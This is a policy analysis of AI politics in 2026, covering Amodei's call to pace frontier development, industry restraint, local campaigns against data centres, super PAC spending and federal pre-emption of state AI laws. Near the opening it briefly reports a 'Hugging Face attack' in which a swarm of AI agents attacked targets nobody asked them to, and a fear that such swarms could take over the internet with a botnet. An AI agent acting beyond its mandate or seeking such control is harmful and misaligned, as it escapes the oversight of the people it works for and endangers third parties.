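Four days after the resignation, Coxon's former chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its next generation. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

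Amodei did not want training to stop. He thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now that researchers could learn a great deal from newer models, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was the only one it could take alone.

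Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. He and Amodei later took their warnings to the UN Security Council. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not remove the danger Amodei described, since a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Of these three rivals, only Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to bring in evaluators.

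### Whether restraint suits the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Marc Andreessen in effect accused AI executives of it when he cast them as bootleggers. China's Global Times made a similar charge about Amodei's plan, describing it as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had doubted an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown. He said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

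Anthropic has interests to protect. It sold shares to the public in November 2026 and spends money on elections. Its policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also fits the charge. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting them, and that Amodei wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Cheap copies compete with Claude, so a crackdown would help Anthropic's sales whether or not it improved safety. Amodei says the company has never called for a ban on open-weight models.

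The laws that Amodei proposed at the end of November fit the charge less well. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. One rule would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, which would restrict the leading company most. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even if they obey the rules. A company that wanted easy regulation would more likely ask for one mild federal law that overrode the states and limited lawsuits. However, the compulsory audits and evaluators he also wants are closer to the tests and licences that favour large companies.

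The companies' usual reply is that none of them can safely slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI held that month that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules.

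Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. But if racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2, each company prefers to slow down, as long as it can be sure that the other will too. Companies that believe their own warnings should be closer to this second case, and so need proof of what their rivals are doing more than they need penalties. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that proof. An agreement might still need the government's help, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce.

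The reply explains why Anthropic does not stop by itself, but not why it should oppose stopping together with its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would apply even if every rival stopped. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone.

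Amodei also argues that a careful company at the frontier improves the others. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in adopting them. This is a use of what Hirschman called exit, and it depends on researchers being scarce. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field and that the method still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the argument that Anthropic has to lead.

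### What the companies did

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. Under that rule, they would know much of what an insider knows without having the same financial reason to keep quiet.

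This access was still more limited than an employee's, and the companies had tried to restrict it further. According to CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. The companies also choose their own evaluators. The arrangement has still made some uncomfortable information public. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

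Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify either the original date or the new one. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, when a false statement could have had legal consequences. But the company continued to release products, including new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading.

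Anthropic had also slowed down on its own before. Amodei wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Altman. Companies can slow down for weeks or months without waiting for their rivals, though Amodei's account suggests they lose part of their lead.

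Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step, and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days could add a year to a year and a half.

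## Local campaigns against data centres

County boards can refuse to allow data centres, the warehouses full of computers that run AI models, and in 2025 and 2026 many did. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a big city, and they need land, power lines, water and the consent of local officials. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic could have forced the company to postpone its next model, which it did by at least six weeks.

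Olson's theory explains why local opposition is easier to organise than a march about extinction. In Coweta County, Georgia, opponents of a $17 billion campus called Project Sail needed 10,971 valid signatures to force a public vote. They got 11,065, according to CBS News Atlanta's *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*, so the petition would have failed without the work of one volunteer who collected 95 signatures. Each volunteer had a far higher chance of making a difference than a marcher in London, and much of the benefit would go to the people who did the work.

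Campaigners can also show more easily who is responsible for local harm. A data centre's neighbours know what they object to, who is building it and which officials will vote on it. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems and found that the outcome depended partly on how tangible the harm was and whether people could trace it to someone. They chose well-documented cases, so the study cannot show how often challengers win.

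### How a developer gets permission to build

A developer usually starts with an option on the land, which is a right to buy it later at an agreed price. This lets the developer back out cheaply if it does not get the permits. Residents have no say in a private sale and may not hear of it. In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, construction of a large data centre began less than a month after residents learned of the plan, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

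Residents have the most power over zoning, the rules on what an owner may build where. These rules rarely allow data centres on farmland, so a developer has to ask elected officials for a change. Eastland (2026), in *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac Creek Applications*, describes a developer in Stafford County, Virginia, that needed three approvals. The county supervisors refused to amend the county's long-term plan, to rezone the land from agriculture to heavy industry, and to permit an electrical substation. The refusal to rezone would probably have been enough to block the project.

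The developer also needs a power connection. The utility works out whether the grid can carry the load, and state regulators decide who pays for new lines. Residents can object at the regulators' hearings, which may cause delay, but they have no vote. State leaders have more power. In August 2026 the governor of Texas paused new connections until the state had audited its grid. Limits on water use can also effectively block a project. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

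Many data centre projects depend on tax breaks. A town that refuses a tax break does not ban the project, but it may make another town more attractive to the developer. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote on any special tax district worth $10 million or more, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Residents of Independence, Missouri, also wanted a vote on a data centre's tax incentives, but a judge ruled that they had no right to one.

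Officials normally have to hold a public hearing before they change the zoning. Residents cannot veto the change there, but they learn when and where they can object and who will vote. If they lose, they can sometimes petition for a referendum, though officials may try to prevent one. The village of Ashville, Ohio, declared its deal with the developer EdgeConneX an emergency, which in Ohio usually rules out a referendum. As Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* reports, the state's supreme court ordered the village to send the petition to the county board, and in November voters rejected the deal.

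Campaigners have to act early. Once a developer has its final permits or has started to build, state law often gives it vested rights, so later restrictions do not apply to it.

### How Peculiar kept a data centre out

Diode Ventures wanted to build a $1.5 billion data centre in Peculiar, a small town in Missouri. Residents formed a group called Peaceful Peculiar, came to planning meetings in large numbers and lobbied councillors about noise, light, electricity and property values. Campaigners in another state helped them. In October 2024 the town removed data centres from its permitted land uses, and the project ended. Some accounts date the council's unanimous refusal to September.

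If a council rejects a single application, the developer can sue or return with a smaller plan. Peculiar changed its rules instead, so Diode could no longer apply. But a later council could restore the old wording, which fits Pi and colleagues' finding that victories over AI are often partial or reversible.

Zoning works much the same way across the United States, so a group that has won can teach others what to do. Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the opposition and sells reports on it, thinks this has happened widely, and wrote in its report *Q1 2026* that communities had absorbed "an opposition playbook" by early 2026.

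### The growth of the opposition in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, local opponents blocked or delayed data centre projects worth at least $156 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. In the first three months of 2026, the firm counted at least 75 more blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months, according to Fortune (2026).

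Most Americans oppose having a data centre in their area. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of adults opposed a local AI data centre, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked about it in 2001, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that also ended in March found 49% opposed to a local data centre, but this had risen to 61% by July. Gallup's question mentioned AI, which may explain some of the difference between the two organisations' results.

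Legislators in 14 states followed with proposals for moratoriums in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but the governor vetoed it. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium by pausing some environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. South Dakota instead barred the state from limiting local governments' power to ban data centres, according to MultiState. Henry's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* reports that campaigners in Ohio seeking a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts missed the 2026 ballot and now hope for 2027.

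A bill introduced in Congress in March 2026 would stop construction of AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. The bill restricts data centres in order to get AI regulated, which most local campaigns do not attempt. It has not reached a vote.

On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. They approved 27 restrictions and defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centres. There is no official national total because county and town officials certify the results separately, but Bonatesta's count for the election site Ballotpedia lists the measures by type and is consistent.

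Other counts are less reliable. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, first say that all but one of 47 measures passed, with eight still being counted, and later say that 44 of 47 passed. They probably mistook the total for the whole year for one day's total. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reaches 47 by adding six earlier votes to the 41. Voters favoured limits in 46 of those 47.

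Only five of the 40 results were full bans, and another twelve were partial bans. Nine were advisory votes with no legal force, including all seven in Illinois. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the results when it reports that voters everywhere but Harwood banned construction or halted all planned projects.

Voters in two towns supported data centres. In Harwood, North Dakota, they rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). A councillor had warned that the developer might remove its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Both data centres were already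 under construction, so residents could no longer keep them out but could still lose the money they would bring in.

### Whether refusals reduce computing power or move it

The totals for blocked and delayed projects overstate what AI companies have lost. In Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, only $18 billion (28%) of the total had been blocked, and the rest had been delayed. Dollar values are also a poor guide to computing power. In Clarksville, for example, the bond limit is more than eight times the project's reported cost. A total in megawatts would be more useful because it could be compared with the capacity still being built.

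Construction has continued. Metropolitan Atlanta leads the country in building data centres despite strong opposition across Georgia, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026). Harwood's data centre is due to reach full capacity in 2027. But refusals seem to have made approved sites scarce. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* cites early market commentary that such sites are gaining value because their owners face less new competition. Like Yandle's bootleggers, these owners profit from bans that others won.

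Local refusals mostly cause delay, as a simple calculation shows. If each town refuses with probability q, independently of the others, a developer needs 1/(1 − q) applications on average to get one approval. That is two if half of all towns refuse and ten if nine in ten do. Applying in several places at once shortens the delay. Local campaigns would therefore have to win almost everywhere to stop construction, whereas a state moratorium blocks it in hundreds of towns at once. Several candidates for governor who promised moratoriums won in November, and Slade and colleagues estimate that the new governors threaten 41% of planned American data centres.

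Some blocked projects do move elsewhere. In Arizona, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project after local authorities blocked the rezoning, then announced a revised one near Buckeye's airport with the mayor's support. After the votes in Ohio, the industry lobbyist Brad Tietz told WVXU (*Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026) that he hoped the state would not "send us to other states". He has an interest in making Ohio worry about losing projects, but developers do have other states to choose from.

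A developer that builds its own power station can say that it is not raising its neighbours' electricity bills, but the neighbours then have a new source of pollution to object to. Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, have fought Elon Musk's xAI over pollution from its data centre there. In Ashville, EdgeConneX planned its own gas-fired power station and meant to ask a state board for permission, which would have taken part of the decision away from the village.

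Companies are also building abroad. In Visakhapatnam, India, where Google plans a 1-gigawatt data centre, the state government has approved more than 6.5 gigawatts of capacity, over 260 times the 25-megawatt limit that several American towns have chosen. There is no evidence that American refusals caused this, and Google has other reasons to build in India. Residents there also protest, and in September 2026 a local convention demanded a moratorium.

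So far, the campaigns have probably made data centres slower and more expensive to build in the United States without reducing the computing power available to the leading companies by much.

### When local resistance changed nuclear policy

Local campaigns against nuclear power faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared these campaigns in four democracies. He argued that the campaigns' success depended less on how angry people were than on how open the political system was to new demands and how well the government could carry out its policies.

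| Country | Open to opponents | Able to carry out policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | National policy changed |
| United States | Yes | No | Delays, higher costs, cancelled reactors |
| West Germany | No | No | Occupied sites, court cases, stalemate |
| France | No | Yes | Building continued almost unaffected |

Sweden changed its policy because a national party took up the cause. The Centre Party campaigned against nuclear power and won the prime minister's office in 1976. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to limit the country to 12 reactors and close them all by 2010, although later governments abandoned that deadline. American opponents could delay reactors through many hearings and courts, but they never won a national decision against nuclear power. Even so, American utilities ordered no reactors for about three decades after 1978. Slower growth in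 electricity demand and high interest rates also contributed, and Kitschelt, who compared only four countries, could not fully separate these causes from the politics.

The United States still fits Kitschelt's description. Opponents have many ways to challenge a data centre through towns, states and courts, and the federal government cannot easily make a county accept one. His theory therefore predicts more delay and expense, and no national policy unless a governing party adopts the cause.

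Delay may matter more for AI than for nuclear power because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, whereas a reactor that opened two years late could still run for decades. But it may matter less in another way, since a company can train a model in India and sell it in Ohio, while a country has to generate most of its electricity at home or close by.

### Whether it matters that residents worry about bills and noise

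Most opponents of data centres are not trying to stop AI. When Gallup asked them why they were opposed, half mentioned the use of water, energy or other resources. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while the share who wanted more government regulation of AI stayed at 68%. If fear of AI had caused the rise, that share would probably have changed too. Kristin Wade, who gathered signatures against Project Sail, works in technology and told CBS News Atlanta that the country needs data centres, but not on rural conservation land.

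Yet a company that cannot build a data centre loses the same computing power whatever the neighbours' reasons for opposing it. Limits of 25 megawatts allow ordinary data centres but exclude the huge ones that matter most for frontier AI. AI is the main reason companies are building new data centres, although Tietz is right that not every data centre serves AI.

Local reasons can be an advantage in court. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had found a way to dispose of the waste. Utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California said its purpose was economic. The court would probably have struck down a law based on fear of radiation. A county that cites water and noise may likewise have a stronger case than one that says it wants to stop superintelligence.

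Opponents' motives matter more once a company offers a deal. After the November votes, a trade group whose members include the developers QTS and Vantage published a "Good Actor Pledge", in which they promised to pay for their own power, use less water and create local jobs. The village of Perry, Ohio, had already voted for a similar rule, which requires developers who want certain tax breaks to back their promises of jobs and revenue with financial guarantees. Residents who wanted lower bills could reasonably accept such terms and let the data centre go ahead. Wade would accept a data centre on land already zoned for industry. PauseAI's members could accept neither arrangement, because the company would still get its computers.

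## Elections, lobbying and the industry's response

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politics because laws are harder to avoid than local opposition. If one village rejects a data centre, the developer can try another. Most of the money supports light rules and a single national standard, though Anthropic has funded the opposing side. Polls show that most Americans want more regulation of AI, but by December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

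### How an unpopular industry can get its way

Olson's theory of collective action applies to companies as well as protesters. One clause in a bill can be worth billions of dollars to a handful of AI companies, so each has good reason to pay lobbyists for years. Each voter harmed by the clause loses little and will probably never hear of it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this client politics, in which a small group gets the benefits of a policy while everyone else shares the losses. Such lobbying works less well once the public notices the issue, as it has with data centres.

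Campaign spending has the most effect per dollar in primaries, where a party's voters choose its candidate. If 60,000 people vote in a primary and 300,000 in the November election, a super PAC with $3 million can spend $50 per voter in the primary but only $10 in November. Primary voters also cannot choose by party, which leaves more room for advertising to persuade them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail. Their best estimate of its effect on which candidate people chose in US general elections was zero, but they found effects in primaries.

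Donors also get meetings more easily. In an earlier experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting and told only some of them that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office had been told this. A meeting lets a lobbyist ask for an exemption or a later starting date, though it does not decide a vote.

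Companies that want no new law also benefit from how hard it is to pass one. A bill has to pass both chambers of Congress, usually with the support of 60 of the 100 senators, and avoid a presidential veto, so its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that whoever defended existing policy usually won, while the richer side did not win much more often than the poorer one.

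An industry that is losing at one level of government can also turn to another. When American towns began to ban smoking in public places, tobacco companies lobbied state legislatures for weaker laws that overrode the towns' bans. AI companies have tried to do the same to state laws through pre-emption, meaning federal law or policy that overrides or blocks them.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

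In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill that needed only a simple majority to pass. States that kept enforcing their AI laws risked losing money from a $42 billion broadband programme. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the plan. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws or worried about the broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed a weaker version with Cruz but then abandoned it, saying it could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

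The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, but opposition to it was weaker than the margin suggests. MeriTalk reports that Cruz himself voted to remove it, though he had not changed his mind about state laws. Blackburn objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed its own protections, a position that does not rule out pre-emption later.

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the executive order he signed on 11 December 2025 relied on lawsuits and funding cuts. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would lose part of their broadband funding. Trump also asked two federal agencies to look for ways to override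 state laws with their existing powers, and told his advisers to draft a national law that would leave in place state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

Sanders and Schneier overstated the order's effect when they wrote that it "neutered" the states. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the next year, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. The administration had more success in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months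 later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so defying the White House on AI does not seem to have hurt him.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination with a milder one based on giving people notice. No court had ordered the change, though lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but it had already postponed the original act once under pressure from business.

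Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images remains in force, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued over the ban in July, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed, and the courts have not yet decided whether the ban violates free speech.

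Congress returned to the question in June 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill that would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

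After the November elections, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than federal law does, into a floor, which would override only weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At the end of November, the year's main attempts to override state laws were still an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

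### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections, each with one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic and Amodei. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its money to a linked nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. This condition has limited effect, because the gift can free other donors' money for campaigns.

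NDTV Profit gives these results, from a few days after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| Network | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |

An independent tracker put AI super PACs' spending at $79 million, compared with $117 million in the table. The tracker covers only House and Senate races, which probably explains part of the gap, since Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

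Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. For example, a super PAC that backed 40 candidates with a 97% chance of winning each and eight with a 25% chance each could expect about 41 winners out of 48, even if its money changed no votes. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency industry doing much the same in 2024, when 27 of the 39 candidates endorsed by one of its groups had at least a 90% chance of victory. Backing near-certain winners makes a group look powerful and earns it some gratitude.

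White also found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, and had spent $74.7 million on losers. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race. White also combines the two AI networks, so a defeat for a candidate Public First backed counts as a defeat for the industry. The figures show that money often failed, but they are a poor measure of how voters received Leading the Future's position on AI.

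A better test is what politicians do in office, and some have already disappointed their backers. Byron Donalds, who won in Florida with Leading the Future's help, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The network may still get meetings with both men, which could be enough to weaken a bill. Super PACs also try to influence politicians they never attack. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). If it succeeded, lawmakers would not introduce some bills, and election results would not show this effect.

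### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, about 42% of it on this race.

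Bores's second-place finish was a strange victory for Leading the Future, because Manhattan's Democrats still chose a supporter of regulation. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The race does not show that the bigger spender wins, because Public First's side had nearly twice as much money and lost.

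The network may have cared more about warning other legislators than about the seat. A state representative who sees a colleague face $8 million in attack ads might work on housing instead of AI. But the campaign also mobilised safety advocates and angered OpenAI's staff. After their protests, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

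By autumn both networks had largely withdrawn from close contests. Sledge calculated, a few days before the election, that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's explanation was that money does more in primaries, where it can make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting. That agrees with Kalla and Broockman's findings. But by then the network also had reason to keep quiet, because opponents could use its support against the candidates it backed.

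### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future made its largest exception for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the network spent about $4.8 million on her, though other counts range from $4.1 million to $4.5 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as the president's puppet, who cared more about his data centres than about the cost of living. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote.

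Brad Carson, who leads Public First with a former Republican congressman, concluded that being in favour of data centres "can't help you", but one race is not enough to show that. A new super PAC close to Leading the Future entered the race only in the final weeks, when the seat already looked in danger (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Its money therefore came partly because Graham was in trouble and should not be treated as the cause of her defeat, though it did make Andrews's attack easier to believe.

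### AI and the swing to the Democrats

Republicans lost heavily in the midterms. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and they took six governorships from Republicans. A swing of that size would have defeated many candidates sympathetic to the AI industry even if AI had not been a campaign issue.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then (87%) were "boosters". Newsweek does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who survived in similar districts. If it was also 87%, the defeated members' views on AI made no difference. The ratings also show that Republicans in general were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so defeated Republicans would tend to be friendly to them in any case.

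In these races, party predicted the result better than the source of a candidate's AI money. Candidates who broke the party pattern on AI are more informative than those who followed it. Most Republicans in close races lost whichever AI network had backed them, including those Public First supported. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed in his primary, kept his seat.

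The swing cannot explain Representative Jimmy Gomez's loss in Los Angeles, though, because he lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that describes itself as a group of workers and activists, had spent more than $1 million against him. But Gonzalez-Torres was also challenging an established incumbent from the left in a bad year for incumbents, so AI may not have been the reason he lost.

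Democrats clearly thought the subject would help them. Their campaigns and allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, and also attacked Republicans over corruption and the cost of living. The advertisements may have added to the swing by making a general complaint about corruption more concrete. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear hostile voters more than pro-AI spending.

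Two authors of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, will enter the House in January. But a Democratic majority cannot pass a law alone. Even if every Democratic senator supported a bill, it would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. It would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to overcome a veto by Trump. Democrats also disagree about how to proceed, since some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI that would take work from their own committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which could help find the Republican votes needed.

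### State laws and a voluntary accord

Opponents of unrestricted AI have won most of their legal gains in the states. California passed Wiener's bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. Opponents made further gains with SB 315 in Illinois and a group of California bills in September 2026.

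The industry helped make these laws milder. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators removed that ban and reduced the fines. California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill by Wiener in 2024. SB 53 and the RAISE Act meet campaigners' mildest demand, disclosure, and a developer can comply with both while training any model it likes.

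At the federal level, opponents got a promise from the industry. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. US officials now use "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, so the accord covers more than machines that outperform humans. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described this as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

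Voluntary promises are sometimes useful. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) found that American factories cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which suggests that companies clean up when they expect to be regulated if they don't. By that reasoning, the accord is partly a result of public pressure, and the companies will keep to it as long as they think a law might replace it. The accord also gives Congress an excuse to delay legislation.

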